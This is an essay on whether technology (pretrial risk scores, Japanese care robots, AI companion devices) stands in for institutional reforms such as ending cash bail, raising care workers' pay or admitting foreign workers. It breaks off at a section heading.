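In most American courts, a judge sets bail, a sum of money that defendants deposit to go home until trial and get back by turning up for court. Someone who cannot raise $2,500 can usually pay a bail bond company about $250, which the company keeps, to guarantee the full amount, but stays in jail if even that is too much. *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl) reports that city and county jails hold over 400,000 people awaiting trial.

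Critics object that this system jails people for being poor. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) says that even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job or a home, and that some people plead guilty to crimes they did not commit because it is the quickest way out. In 2012, 12% of the people in New Jersey's jails were there only because they could not pay $2,500 or less, while more dangerous defendants with money could go home.

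The obvious reform is to abolish cash bail, release most defendants and hold a proper hearing for the few whom prosecutors want to keep in jail. Politicians who support this worry that a released defendant will kill someone. A risk score is supposed to make release less frightening by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. On its own, the score is a technological fix because it gives judges new information without changing their powers.

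### How a score works

The Public Safety Assessment, developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, income or employment. The calculation is simple addition, and the scoring sheet is published in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

Suppose police arrest a man of 22 for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a non-violent misdemeanour. He missed a court date last year and has never served a sentence in jail. The sheet gives him these points:

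| | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

If prosecutors had dropped his other charge the day before, his points for a new arrest would have fallen from 7 to 4, and his score from 5 to 3. Courts must do this arithmetic with software, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand.

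The judge receives the three results and a recommendation from a local table that matches scores to conditions of release. In New Jersey the recommendation can be release without conditions, release under one of four levels of monitoring, or no release. The lightest monitoring is a monthly phone call, and the heaviest can include an ankle tag or confinement at home. The judge can disregard the recommendation.

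The scores separate people by risk. New Jersey Courts found that, among defendants released between 2021 and 2023, 11 to 13% of those with the lowest score for a new arrest faced a new charge while awaiting trial, compared with 58 to 66% of those with the highest. The violence flag is much less reliable. Between 16 and 20% of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge, compared with about 8% of the rest. If those figures hold for defendants generally, a judge who jailed everyone with a flag would jail four or five people who would not have faced a new violent charge for each one who would.

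### Kentucky changed the information and kept the discretion

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. The law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but a judge could override the default just by giving a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results using records of more than a million cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The total number of people released rose much less, presumably because many of those spared bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and arrests of people awaiting trial also increased. After allowing for different trends across the state, Stevenson found that the score had no effect on racial disparities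 in detention.

Even the change in bail did not last. More than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges went back to their old habits. This was understandable, because Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may blame a judge for a crime committed by someone released but will rarely hear about a harmless person who spent a month in jail.

Kentucky later took the decision away from judges for certain low-level defendants, who were released automatically without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) estimates that this cut the total hours those defendants spent in detention by 43%. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests rose by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The programme covered only minor cases, so it does not show what automatic release would do in burglary cases. But it suggests that the risk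 score's weak effect in Kentucky had more to do with judges' freedom to ignore it than with anything peculiar to the state. Cash bail remained common in Kentucky, with nearly 60% of cases subject to it, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*.

### New Jersey changed the law as well

New Jersey introduced the Public Safety Assessment in January 2017 as one part of a much larger reform. Judges almost stopped using cash bail, setting it as an initial condition only three times that year. The state had amended its constitution to let them hold dangerous defendants without bail, but only at a prosecutor's request and after a hearing. Courts had to decide on release within 48 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and prosecutors had to meet deadlines for indictment and trial. The state also set up an office to monitor people after release. The office relied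 on court fees until 2019, when the legislature gave it $24.2 million a year.

The jail figures in New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants* look impressive, although the timing complicates them.

| Date | People in jail awaiting trial |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | 9,235 |
| January 2017, when the law took effect | 7,326 |
| June 2018 | 5,347 |
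| June 2020 | 4,625 |
| June 2022 | 6,836 |
| June 2025 | 6,661 |

The number had already fallen by a fifth before the law took effect. The reform may still have caused some of that drop, since several counties tried parts of it early and judges were in training during 2016. The number fell by another 37% by June 2020, then rose again when the pandemic stopped jury trials and cases took longer.

Anderson and colleagues at the research organisation MDRC tried to separate the reform's effect from the earlier trend. They used records from 2009 to mid-2016 to predict what would have happened in 2017 without the reform. They predicted that 22% of people arrested on more serious charges would have remained in jail after their release hearings, but the actual figure was 7%. Newark's police were cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches at about the same time, which could have reduced arrests, but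 leaving out Newark's county did not greatly change the pattern of arrests. Arnold Ventures paid for both the evaluation and the score, which is a reason for some caution, though the state's own jail counts also fell sharply.

The evaluation attributes the results to the reform as a whole and cannot isolate the score's contribution. One episode suggests that the policy attached to a score matters at least as much as the score. New Jersey police also use the score to decide whether to send someone home with a court date or seek a warrant, which means at least a night or two in jail. At first the attorney general's guidelines let officers seek a warrant if either of the two main scores was 4 or higher. In May 2017 he lowered the threshold to 3, which made defendants with two scores of 3 more likely to go to jail even though they were no more dangerous than before. The share of serious cases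 that began with a warrant had dropped, but it moved back towards its old level in the second half of the year.

The reform has lasted much better in its main purpose than in its effect on the total jail population. In annual one-day counts from 2020 to 2024, at most 1.2% of people in New Jersey's jails were there on bail of $2,500 or less. About 90% of released defendants came to court before the pandemic, and more than 90% have since. The share charged with a new serious offence while awaiting trial was just under 14% at first, rose to about 20% during the pandemic and was 17.6% for people arrested in 2023. Longer waits for trial account for at least part of that rise, since they give people more time to be arrested again.

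### California and the reformers who changed their minds

California passed a law in 2018 that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Courts would have used the scores to sort most arrested people into low, medium and high risk, and judges would have had broad powers to keep people in jail before trial. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, about 56% of voters rejected the law.

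Some of the bill's opponents wanted to abolish cash bail. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branches had supported an earlier version but came out against the final one before it passed, because they feared judges would use their new powers to jail more people. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk scores for years, announced that they could no longer be part of its plans for reform, because it had come to believe that they built past racial injustice into new decisions.

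The scoring sheet shows the basis for their concern about race. If two people carry the same illegal drug and police search only one of them, the resulting misdemeanour conviction adds a point to each of that person's three totals at the next arrest. New Jersey's experience gives this argument a little support. Black people made up 54% of the state's jail population in 2012 and 56% in October 2024, compared with 15% of its residents. The reform reduced the number of people jailed in every racial group but did not make the jail population more representative of the state. This seriously disappoints those who expected the score to reduce disparities, but it is not evidence that the score made them worse.

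Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* raises a different problem, which is that risk scores rely on the behaviour of people released in the past, often before courts tried to help them return to court. If a court starts sending text-message reminders and fewer people miss their hearings, a score based on older records will exaggerate the risk. Judges may then jail people because of a danger that the reform has already reduced. Courts can fix this by updating the score regularly, but a county with few staff and an old contract may not do so.

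Defenders reply that judges predict danger in any case, and that a published score is easier to check than a hunch. They also argue that the score makes release politically safer, since a judge can point to it if someone is arrested again. New Jersey's reform won support across party lines, under a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature. The state's chief public defender told Arnold Ventures that agreement among people of different ideologies was the most important reason it succeeded. *New Jersey sets an example in data-driven justice*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the new system within months.

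This is good evidence that a package containing a score can attract conservatives. It is weaker evidence that the score itself attracts them, because the same package let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail, which prosecutors had good reason to want. In California, a similar combination helped split the reformers. Nobody knows whether a law without the score would have survived the referendum, since the bail bond companies would have fought it too.

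### Illinois ended cash bail without relying on the score

Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely when the Pretrial Fairness Act took effect in September 2023. Prosecutors may ask a judge to detain people charged with certain offences, but they must prove that detention is necessary. Risk scores play a minor role. Judges may consider one, but it cannot be their only reason for keeping someone in jail.

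*Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the law's first year the average jail population fell by 14% in Chicago's Cook County and other urban counties, and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 jail populations had risen again, though the statewide total was still below its earlier level. By 2026 Cook County's jail held more people than before the law, according to The Chicago Reporter (2026).

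The rebound in Chicago seems to have come mainly from prosecutors. A new chief prosecutor took office in Cook County in December 2024, and her office asked for detention more often. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago concluded that the jail grew in the first half of 2025 mainly because of changes in the rate of these requests, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *State's Attorney Burke Is Increasing Pretrial Jailing*. Judges granted about 64% of the requests that year (Miller 2026, *Isabel's afternoon roundup*). So a change in the law, too, can lose some of its effect when officials use their remaining discretion.

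The scores did little to restrain judges. In 2025 the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, a reform coalition, sent volunteers to watch detention hearings in Chicago. Its report, available from the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), found that about 30% of the defendants observed had scores low enough to suggest release with few conditions, yet judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80% of this group. Prosecutors had asked for detention in all of these cases, often because of the charge, so the 80% figure exaggerates how often judges disregard scores in general. The result still resembles what happened in Kentucky.

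The predicted disaster did not happen either. In the law's first year, the share of people who missed court was slightly below the previous 25.1%, the Daily Herald reports, although it rose from 28.1% to 31% for felonies that no longer allow detention. Reported crime fell by 11%, but it was falling across the country, and the Loyola researchers declined to credit the law. Three years on, the two sides cite different figures. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect*, emphasises that fewer people are in jail before trial statewide. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), in *Three things to know three years later*, point to a rise in new charges in Cook County, but a before-and-after count in one county cannot show that the law caused it.

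### Bail law in 2026

Cash bail remains legal in Kentucky and California, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges may not jail people solely because they cannot afford bail. Illinois has kept its law ending cash bail. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended cash bail and the federal money those places might lose for it.

New Jersey has kept its reform while making it stricter for people accused of certain gun crimes and car thefts. The amendments change what the monitoring office recommends, but a judge still makes the decision. The bigger threat to the reform may be funding, because a legislature has to pay for supervision every year, unlike a risk score, which it can buy once. The office was monitoring 18,741 people in 2018 and 45,794 in 2025, or about 115 per staff member, and the New Jersey Judiciary has asked for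 another $12.4 million a year.

### A score without a change in the law

Judges in Kentucky could still demand money from a poor defendant with a low score, and after a few years many of them did. New Jersey had almost eliminated that option, and Illinois had abolished it. The number of people in jail later rose again in both states, but they did not go back to jailing large numbers of people for being unable to pay a few hundred dollars. The legal change explains this better than the score does, because Illinois got this result while giving the score very little weight.

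The states also differ in ways that could explain part of the contrast. New Jersey appoints its judges, while Kentucky and Illinois elect theirs. Illinois had banned commercial bail bonds decades earlier, so abolishing cash bail did not threaten an industry like the one that fought California's law. But Kentucky had also banned them and kept cash bail, so the absence of that industry was not enough to bring about abolition.

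It is harder to say whether the score displaced a stronger reform in Kentucky. Without a score, the state might have gone further, or it might have done nothing. But the score did not rule out more reform, since Kentucky later introduced automatic release. Cook County's judges had also been using risk scores for years before Illinois abolished cash bail.

A state law may not be necessary. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 as part of a plan to jail fewer people, and trained its judges and magistrates in when to release defendants. According to Arnold Ventures, an MDRC study of more than 60,000 people there found less use of cash bail and more releases, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. The county changed its policies along with the information it gave judges, but local policies are easier to abandon than a statute.

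## Care robots and foreign care workers in Japan

Care robots are meant to let Japan manage with fewer workers than it would otherwise need, whereas bail scores advise judges whom the state already employs. The robots lift people out of bed, monitor them at night or lead them in exercises, and the government has promoted them since the early 2010s as part of its response to an ageing population. Japan could also change its institutions by paying care workers more, admitting more of them from abroad, or giving families more help. In late 2026 its minister for foreigner policy reportedly wanted fewer foreign workers because AI would do more of the work.

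### The shortage and three possible reforms

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, and the health ministry expects the country to need 2.72 million by 2040. The Ministry of Justice's *特定技能制度及び育成就労制度の受入れ見込数について（案）*, a draft of the limits on foreign workers, puts the need at 2,357,300 by March 2029. That is 259,300 more than the 2023 workforce, excluding foreigners on the main skilled-worker visa. These foreigners already fill part of the gap. The Justice Ministry's *特定技能１号の受入れ見込数及び在留者数について（令和８年３月末時点・速報値）* counts 74,745 of them in care in March 2026, up 26,332 in a year.

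The most direct reform would be higher pay. The state can raise it because it sets the fees that care homes receive from long-term care insurance, a compulsory scheme that began in 2000. In 2024 care workers earned about ¥83,000 a month less than the average employee. Closing that gap for 2.1 million people would cost up to ¥2 trillion a year, though less in practice because many of them work part-time. The whole system costs around ¥12 trillion. Taxes, premiums and the charges older people pay would have to rise, so some people oppose the reform for reasons unrelated to robots. The government has preferred smaller steps, such as raising fees by about 2% in June 2026, outside the usual three-year cycle, to fund better wages.

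Japan has gone further in opening immigration to care workers. According to the health ministry's *外国人介護人材の受入れの現状と今後の方向性について* (2026), it created a visa for qualified care workers and began admitting care trainees in 2017, then added the skilled-worker visa in 2019. Foreigners who pass the national care examination can renew the qualified care worker visa indefinitely and bring a spouse and children. People on the skilled-worker visa can normally stay for only five years, without their families. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *海外における外国人介護人材の獲得力強化に関する調査研究事業報告書* (2026) notes that in April 2025 the government also let foreign workers provide care in people's homes.

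Families have gained less. Japan's insurance pays for services but, unlike Germany's, gives no cash to relatives who provide care. About 100,000 people a year leave a job to look after a family member. Cash or longer paid leave would help them, but it might also draw more people, mostly women, out of paid work in a country that is short of workers.

### Robot policy since 2013

In 2013 the government began a programme to develop affordable care robots, including devices that help people move, wash and use the toilet, and devices that alert staff when someone with dementia gets up at night. Its 2015 national robot strategy set a target of a ¥50 billion market for such devices by 2020, and prefectures subsidised care homes that bought them.

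The anthropologist James Wright reports in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that the national government had spent well over $300 million on research and development for care robots by 2018. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, only about a tenth had introduced any.

The $300 million spent on robots was small compared with the cost of wages. At the exchange rate of the time, it was about ¥33 billion, which would have given every care worker an extra ¥10,000 a month for less than two months. So robots can't have displaced a serious pay rise just by using up the money for it.

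Changes to staffing rules may matter more. Since 2024, some private care homes have been allowed to employ 0.9 workers for every three residents, instead of one, if they use monitoring devices and show that they are maintaining the quality of care. A home with 90 residents then needs 27 workers instead of 30. If the devices worked less well than expected and the government restored the old rule, that home would have to find and pay three more people during a labor shortage. This could create some lock-in, although the rule covers only part of the sector.

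By 2026, Japan's ambitions for robots had grown well beyond care. Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, reports a national goal of 10 million AI robots across the economy by 2040, when the population will probably have fallen by almost 11 million. One of the new machines, a wheeled humanoid called D1, has carried trays of dishes in a trial at a hospital in Nagoya. This target is a poor guide to how many workers the robots will replace, because a robot that carries trays may save an hour of work a day or none.

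### Three robots in one care home

Wright did more than eighteen months of fieldwork in Japan from 2016, some of it in a nursing home that was testing three robots. Hug, a lifting machine, was meant to spare workers' backs. Paro, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes noises when people stroke it, was meant to soothe residents with dementia and occupy those who kept calling for staff. Pepper, a humanoid robot, was meant to lead the afternoon exercise session so that workers could do something else.

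Staff stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days. Wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting someone by hand, and it suited only a few residents.

Paro was more popular, but staff had to supervise its use. One resident kept trying to pull off its fur, and another became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Wright saw no sign that it reduced the repetitive behaviour of people with severe dementia.

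Pepper played music and demonstrated arm exercises, but the residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. It had a limited repertoire, and after a few weeks people were bored.

Care workers also had to start the robots, clean them, explain them to residents and put them away. Most of the work the robots added was handling machines, which left less time for talking to people. Workers could chat with residents while lifting them by hand, but when they used Hug, they had to hurry to put the machine back. Workers who used to invent their own afternoon activities copied Pepper's instead.

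These findings come from one home with three devices, and new equipment usually takes time to learn. Better machines might fix some of the problems. A lighter lift would be easier to move, and a robot running a current language model could hold a conversation that Pepper could not. But someone would still need to watch how residents with dementia treated the machine, and even a more talkative Pepper might still need a person beside it to get residents to raise their arms.

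### What happened to staff in hundreds of homes

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka reached a more favourable view of care robots in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), which used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. To estimate the robots' effects, they used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised them. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would have been misleading, because a well-run home with money to spare may buy robots and also find it easy to hire.

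Suppose two similar nursing homes want sensors that show whether a resident has left the bed. One home's prefecture pays half the cost, and the other's pays nothing. The first home is more likely to buy the sensors, for a reason unrelated to how well it is run. If homes in prefectures with higher subsidies also end up with more staff, the robots are probably responsible. This inference fails if those prefectures also helped their nursing homes in other ways, such as recruiting workers for them.

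Homes that adopted the robots had 3 to 8% more staff, and the increase came from care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. Managers also had less trouble keeping their staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought might reflect lighter work, such as fewer night shifts. Nurses who relied on the extra pay for nights may not welcome that change.

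Their later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022, so it could follow changes within the same home. It also distinguished between robots that lift people, robots that help them walk or bathe, and sensors that monitor them. Again, homes that adopted robots gained staff and kept them longer, especially when the robots were monitoring devices. These homes used physical restraints less, and fewer of their residents had pressure sores. Staff put more of their effort into care that needs human contact. These are associations, though, and a home that was already improving might have bought robots as part of the improvement.

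This is almost the opposite of Wright's finding that robots crowded out human contact. The type of device probably explains much of the difference. A sensor under the mattress needs little handling and lets a night worker check on thirty sleeping people without opening their doors, while Hug and Pepper both needed a worker beside them. Wright could also see things that a questionnaire would miss, such as conversation stopping when a machine does the lifting.

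Neither body of research supports the idea that robots will let Japan run its care homes with far fewer people. If homes with robots hire more workers, robots may relieve the shortage mainly by making the job bearable enough that people stay. Better working conditions could also persuade people to stay, and Japan has no obvious reason to choose between the two.

Wright expects robots to increase the demand for migrants. Expensive machines pay for themselves most easily in large, standardised care homes, and if the machines handle the skilled work and communication, employers can hire people with less training and less Japanese. Robot use and immigration would then increase together, but care jobs would get worse.

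### How robots enter the limits on foreign workers

Japan's limits on foreign workers already account for the labor that technology is expected to save. For each industry, officials estimate the shortage of workers in March 2029. They subtract the number of workers they expect robots, software and other improvements to save, then the number they expect to recruit at home. The limit is the remaining shortage. The Ministry of Justice's draft gives the figures below for care and food service.

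| | Care | Food service |
|---|---|---|
| Workers needed | 2,357,300 | 4,811,000 |
| Workers expected without the measures below | 2,098,000 | 4,555,000 |
| Shortage | 259,300 | 256,000 |
| Workers saved by technology and other improvements | 47,100 | 157,700 |
| Extra workers recruited in Japan | 51,500 | 43,000 |
| Places for foreign workers | 160,700 | 55,300 |

The estimate that care will need 47,100 fewer workers assumes that robots and IT will make the sector about 2% more efficient. That gain is modest, but the sector is so large that each percentage point lowers the limit on foreign workers by roughly 23,600. If robots and IT saved no labor, the same subtraction would give a limit of 207,800.

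Officials also assume that the care sector will keep attracting about 10,000 more workers from within Japan each year, as it did recently. They did not calculate how many might come if pay rose substantially, which is the most obvious reform of the sector, so their table has no row for it.

In food service, the assumed labour savings cover more than 60% of the shortage. If they fell short by a tenth, the industry would need nearly 16,000 more workers, over a quarter of the places for foreigners. The ministry's *令和７年度有識者会議のフォローアップについて* records that its expert panel warned against unrealistic productivity targets and wanted officials to check the figures behind the limits against actual results. The ministry promised to examine the results when it sets the limits for the five years from April 2029, so any mistake will affect care homes before then.

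The government also cited technology in its public case for lowering the limit on skilled-worker visas across all industries from 820,000 to about 805,000. LatestLY, citing Kyodo News, reports that the government called the lower figure achievable through higher productivity, including more use of digital technology. But the reduction was under 2%, and the government had made a similar allowance for productivity gains in 2024, when it more than doubled the limit from about 345,000. Such an allowance can evidently accompany a large increase in the limit as well as a small cut.

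In October 2026 officials proposed raising the care sector's limit for skilled-worker visas by 20,000 to 146,900, while keeping the total for care at 160,700, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026). The extra places would be taken from a new trainee programme that starts in April 2027. At the pace of the year to March 2026, foreign care workers would fill the original limit of 126,900 in about two years and the new one near the end of 2028. So the limits are not yet stopping care homes from hiring, but they could soon.

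### When hospital kitchens ran short

The limit on food service took effect much sooner. In January 2026 the cabinet cut the industry's places for skilled foreign workers from 53,000 to 50,000, and 47,714 were filled by the end of March. On 3 April the agriculture minister asked for a halt to new admissions. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan will Aufnahmestopp für ausländische Arbeitskräfte teilweise aufheben*, reports that the halt worsened shortages in hospital, care home and school kitchens, which came under the same limit as restaurants.

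The government now plans to let these kitchens recruit abroad again from April 2027 as an emergency measure. It would move them into the food manufacturing category, which has 133,500 places, 76% of which were filled by the end of July. The cabinet is due to decide in December.

Restaurants would remain shut out. Mynavi Global, a recruitment company for foreign workers in Japan, surveyed 113 restaurant firms in the autumn, and nearly 70% reported a moderate or significant effect on recruitment. *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026) reports that 44.1% of firms outside the big cities called the effect significant, compared with 27.8% of firms in the big cities. Some had higher labour costs or had delayed opening new branches. The sample is small and Mynavi Global makes its money from foreign recruitment, but the results are what one would expect.

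When American growers lost their braceros, tomato growers could use a harvester, while strawberry and asparagus growers cut production. Hospital kitchens in 2026 were more like the strawberry growers, because most of their work is preparing ingredients and cooking, which a robot that carries trays does not do. But a hospital cannot feed fewer patients. It is unclear whether the kitchens would have coped even if the predicted savings had been achieved on time, since the limit was nearly full within months of the cabinet's decision.

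The episode also shows that such a limit is fairly easy to change. Officials proposed an exception about six months after the halt, once it affected hospital patients and schoolchildren, but they have not proposed one for restaurants in provincial towns.

### South Korea's unused visas

Places for foreign care workers can go unfilled even when the limit is generous. South Korea faces a larger shortage than Japan relative to its population, with a projected need for 990,000 more care workers by 2043. It introduced a care visa with 400 places but issued only 41. Filling all 400 would have met only about 0.04% of the projected need.

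The scheme was aimed at foreigners who had studied in South Korea and then qualified as care workers, but few people with a Korean degree want a job that pays little more than the minimum wage. This explanation does not involve robots, and removing the limit would not have helped much. To attract more workers, South Korea would have to raise pay, recruit people who had not studied there, or both. China, which is also ageing fast, issued its own care plan in November 2026, too recently for measurable results.

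Japan has been far better at attracting foreign care workers, but it cannot assume they will keep coming. The Mitsubishi UFJ report, which the health ministry funded, is about how to compete for care workers abroad and has chapters on recruiting in India and Indonesia. So one part of the government is studying how to bring in more carers while another is considering how to limit the number of foreigners.

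### Did robots cause the restrictions?

In early November 2026, Sumikai, a German-language news site about Japan, reported that Kimi Onoda wants to lower the limit on skilled-worker visas in the long term on the grounds that AI will soon be able to take over many tasks (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte*). Onoda is the minister for both foreigner policy and AI strategy (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *ONODA Kimi*). Whether her reasoning holds depends largely on which tasks she had in mind. AI could more plausibly take over office work than washing a frail person, but the skilled-worker visa covers almost no office work.

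Her remark came while the government was preparing much broader limits. The Prime Minister's Office's *外国人の受入れ・秩序ある共生社会実現に関する関係閣僚会議* (2026) records that in July the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked that a basic policy on admitting foreigners be drawn up by the end of the fiscal year in March 2027. *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the policy is to settle how many foreigners may live and work in the country. Japan currently has no overall limit on foreign residents. Tokyo Weekender reports that the options include a target or ceiling for foreigners' share of the population and separate limits for particular visas.

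The order of events suggests that the wish to restrict immigration came before the argument from AI. In July 2025 the far-right party Sanseito made large gains in an upper-house election with the slogan "Japanese first", and a sociologist quoted by DW says the party put foreigners on the political agenda. When Onoda took office that October, she spoke of crime, disruptive behaviour and the misuse of public services by some foreigners, according to FCCJ (2026), the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. In the same month the Immigration Services Agency's *外国人の受入れの基本的な在り方について* (2025) called for a discussion of numerical limits because foreigners' share of the population, then 2.82%, might eventually exceed 10%. Its main concern was the effect on society.

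AI is also a poor rationale for the proposed policy. It might be a reason to admit fewer workers for jobs that machines can do, but a ceiling on foreigners' share of the population would also count students, spouses and children, who aren't admitted to fill jobs. And if confidence in care robots were driving the policy, adding 20,000 skilled-worker visas for care would make little sense.

AI most likely serves as a justification for immigration limits that politicians want for other reasons, but it could still do harm. Politicians find it harder to promise such limits when voters expect their parents' care home to close for lack of staff, and a national target of 10 million robots may reassure those voters. In a July 2026 Jiji Press poll, fewer than 60% of respondents supported more foreign workers and over a third were opposed (Tuoi Tre News, *Support for more foreign workers in Japan falls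 below 60%*, 2026). The poll does not show whether faith in robots affected their views. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents about the robot target before asking about immigration, much as the climate experiments offered some people a green default.

So far, robots have not replaced the policy of admitting foreign care workers. Japan opened care work further to foreigners in 2017, 2019 and 2025, while spending heavily on robots. Nobody knows whether it would have gone further or acted sooner without them. Governments had long avoided calling the admission of foreign workers an immigration policy, and robots were a more comfortable subject for them.

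If Japan tightens its limits on foreign care workers and the robots then work less well than hoped, it could probably still bring in more workers, but later. The cabinet can raise a limit in a few months. Finding the workers would take longer, because a nurse in Indonesia who has spent two years learning German is unlikely to start again with Japanese.

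## AI companions and therapists where human services are short

AI companions mostly go to people who live alone and may speak to nobody all day, whereas Japan's care robots are used in staffed buildings. New York and Washington State pay for a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ, and South Korean local governments hand out a talking doll called Hyodol. In England, some National Health Service (NHS) clinics offer chatbots to people who are waiting for therapy. The competing reform is to pay for more home-care workers, visitors or therapists.

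### ElliQ and New York's waiting lists

ElliQ looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It turns towards people who enter the room, starts conversations, suggests exercises, reminds them to take their medicine and hosts bingo games with other users. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that private customers pay ElliQ's Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, a $250 fee and then at least $40 a month.

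New York's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ companion robots to isolated seniors for free. The state budgeted $700,000 for the program in fiscal year 2023, according to Robotics 24/7's *ElliQ Companion Robot From Intuition Robotics Is Part of New York State*, and WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) put the cost at $1.4 million over two years. The office had placed about 750 of its 900 robots by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Users need Wi-Fi and English, and counties screen out people with dementia.

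Far more older New Yorkers are waiting for help from people. Rebecca Preve, who heads the association of the state's county ageing offices, gave legislators the figures in the table in February 2026 (Preve, 2026, *Written Testimony of Rebecca Preve*). The cost per person is calculated from her totals.

| Service | People waiting | Cost of serving them | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on personal care | 2,223 | $23.7 million | $10,675 |
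| Lighter personal care, such as housekeeping | 2,507 | $8.2 million | $3,290 |
| Friendly visits | 1,461 | $453,000 | $310 |
| Regular phone calls | 662 | $205,000 | $310 |

A year's spending on ElliQ, about $700,000, would have covered only about 2% of the cost of clearing the waiting lists for personal care, including the scheme that lets clients hire their own carers. But the same money would have covered everyone now waiting for a friendly visit or a regular phone call, with about $40,000 left over. Human companionship was not obviously the more expensive option, since each ElliQ costs the state roughly $840 a year, more than twice as much as a visitor. However, the robot is there all day, and money alone does not produce willing visitors.

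Wages are part of the shortage too. In October 2022, New York raised home-care workers' pay by $2 an hour but funded the raise only for providers under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Preve's members had to find the money elsewhere. Their clients at greatest risk of entering a nursing home get less than five hours of hands-on care a week.

### Washington State's robot and its wage freeze

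Washington went further than New York in March 2026 by adding ElliQ to its Medicaid home-care benefits, with no cap on users. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports the maker's claim that no state had done this before. In August, Washington proposed freezing pay for about 80,000 care workers, most of whom earn $22 to $25 an hour.

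*As Washington caregiver union pushes for pay hike, state seeks wage freeze* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) describes a state facing a budget shortfall and does not mention ElliQ, so it gives no evidence that the two decisions are connected. The union's reduced demand would cost about $224 million over two years. ElliQ for 10,000 people would cost $12 million over the same period at the retail price, so the robot's cost does not make the raise unaffordable.

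Intuition Robotics tells the state that its robot, ElliQ, saves money if it keeps someone at home for even one more year. The union argues that better pay also saves money, because people who cannot find a carer end up in nursing homes. If officials came to believe that a $40 subscription could do much of a carer's work, the union would find it harder to argue for a pay rise. So far nobody on the state's side appears to have said that it could.

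### South Korea's dolls

Hyodol is a soft doll that talks like an affectionate grandchild. It reminds people to eat and take their medicine, and it asks them to hold its hand or pat its head. It uses both ChatGPT and prepared scripts to converse. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026), up from about 3,000 distributed by 2021. Local governments supply many of these dolls to people living alone, though the total also includes dolls in nursing homes and dolls that people bought themselves.

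The doll also does some of a welfare worker's job. Holding its hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or an official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. The city calls this "non-face-to-face care". The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* presents the doll as help for social workers who find daily visits difficult.

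South Korea's health ministry plans a national "smart home for seniors" project with companion robots. Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) reports that officials justify it by the coming shortage of care workers. This is an official statement that AI should fill a gap in human care, though not a decision to hire fewer people. Records of how often social workers visited before and after people received companion robots would be much better evidence of whether the robots replace human care.

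### What New York's 95% means

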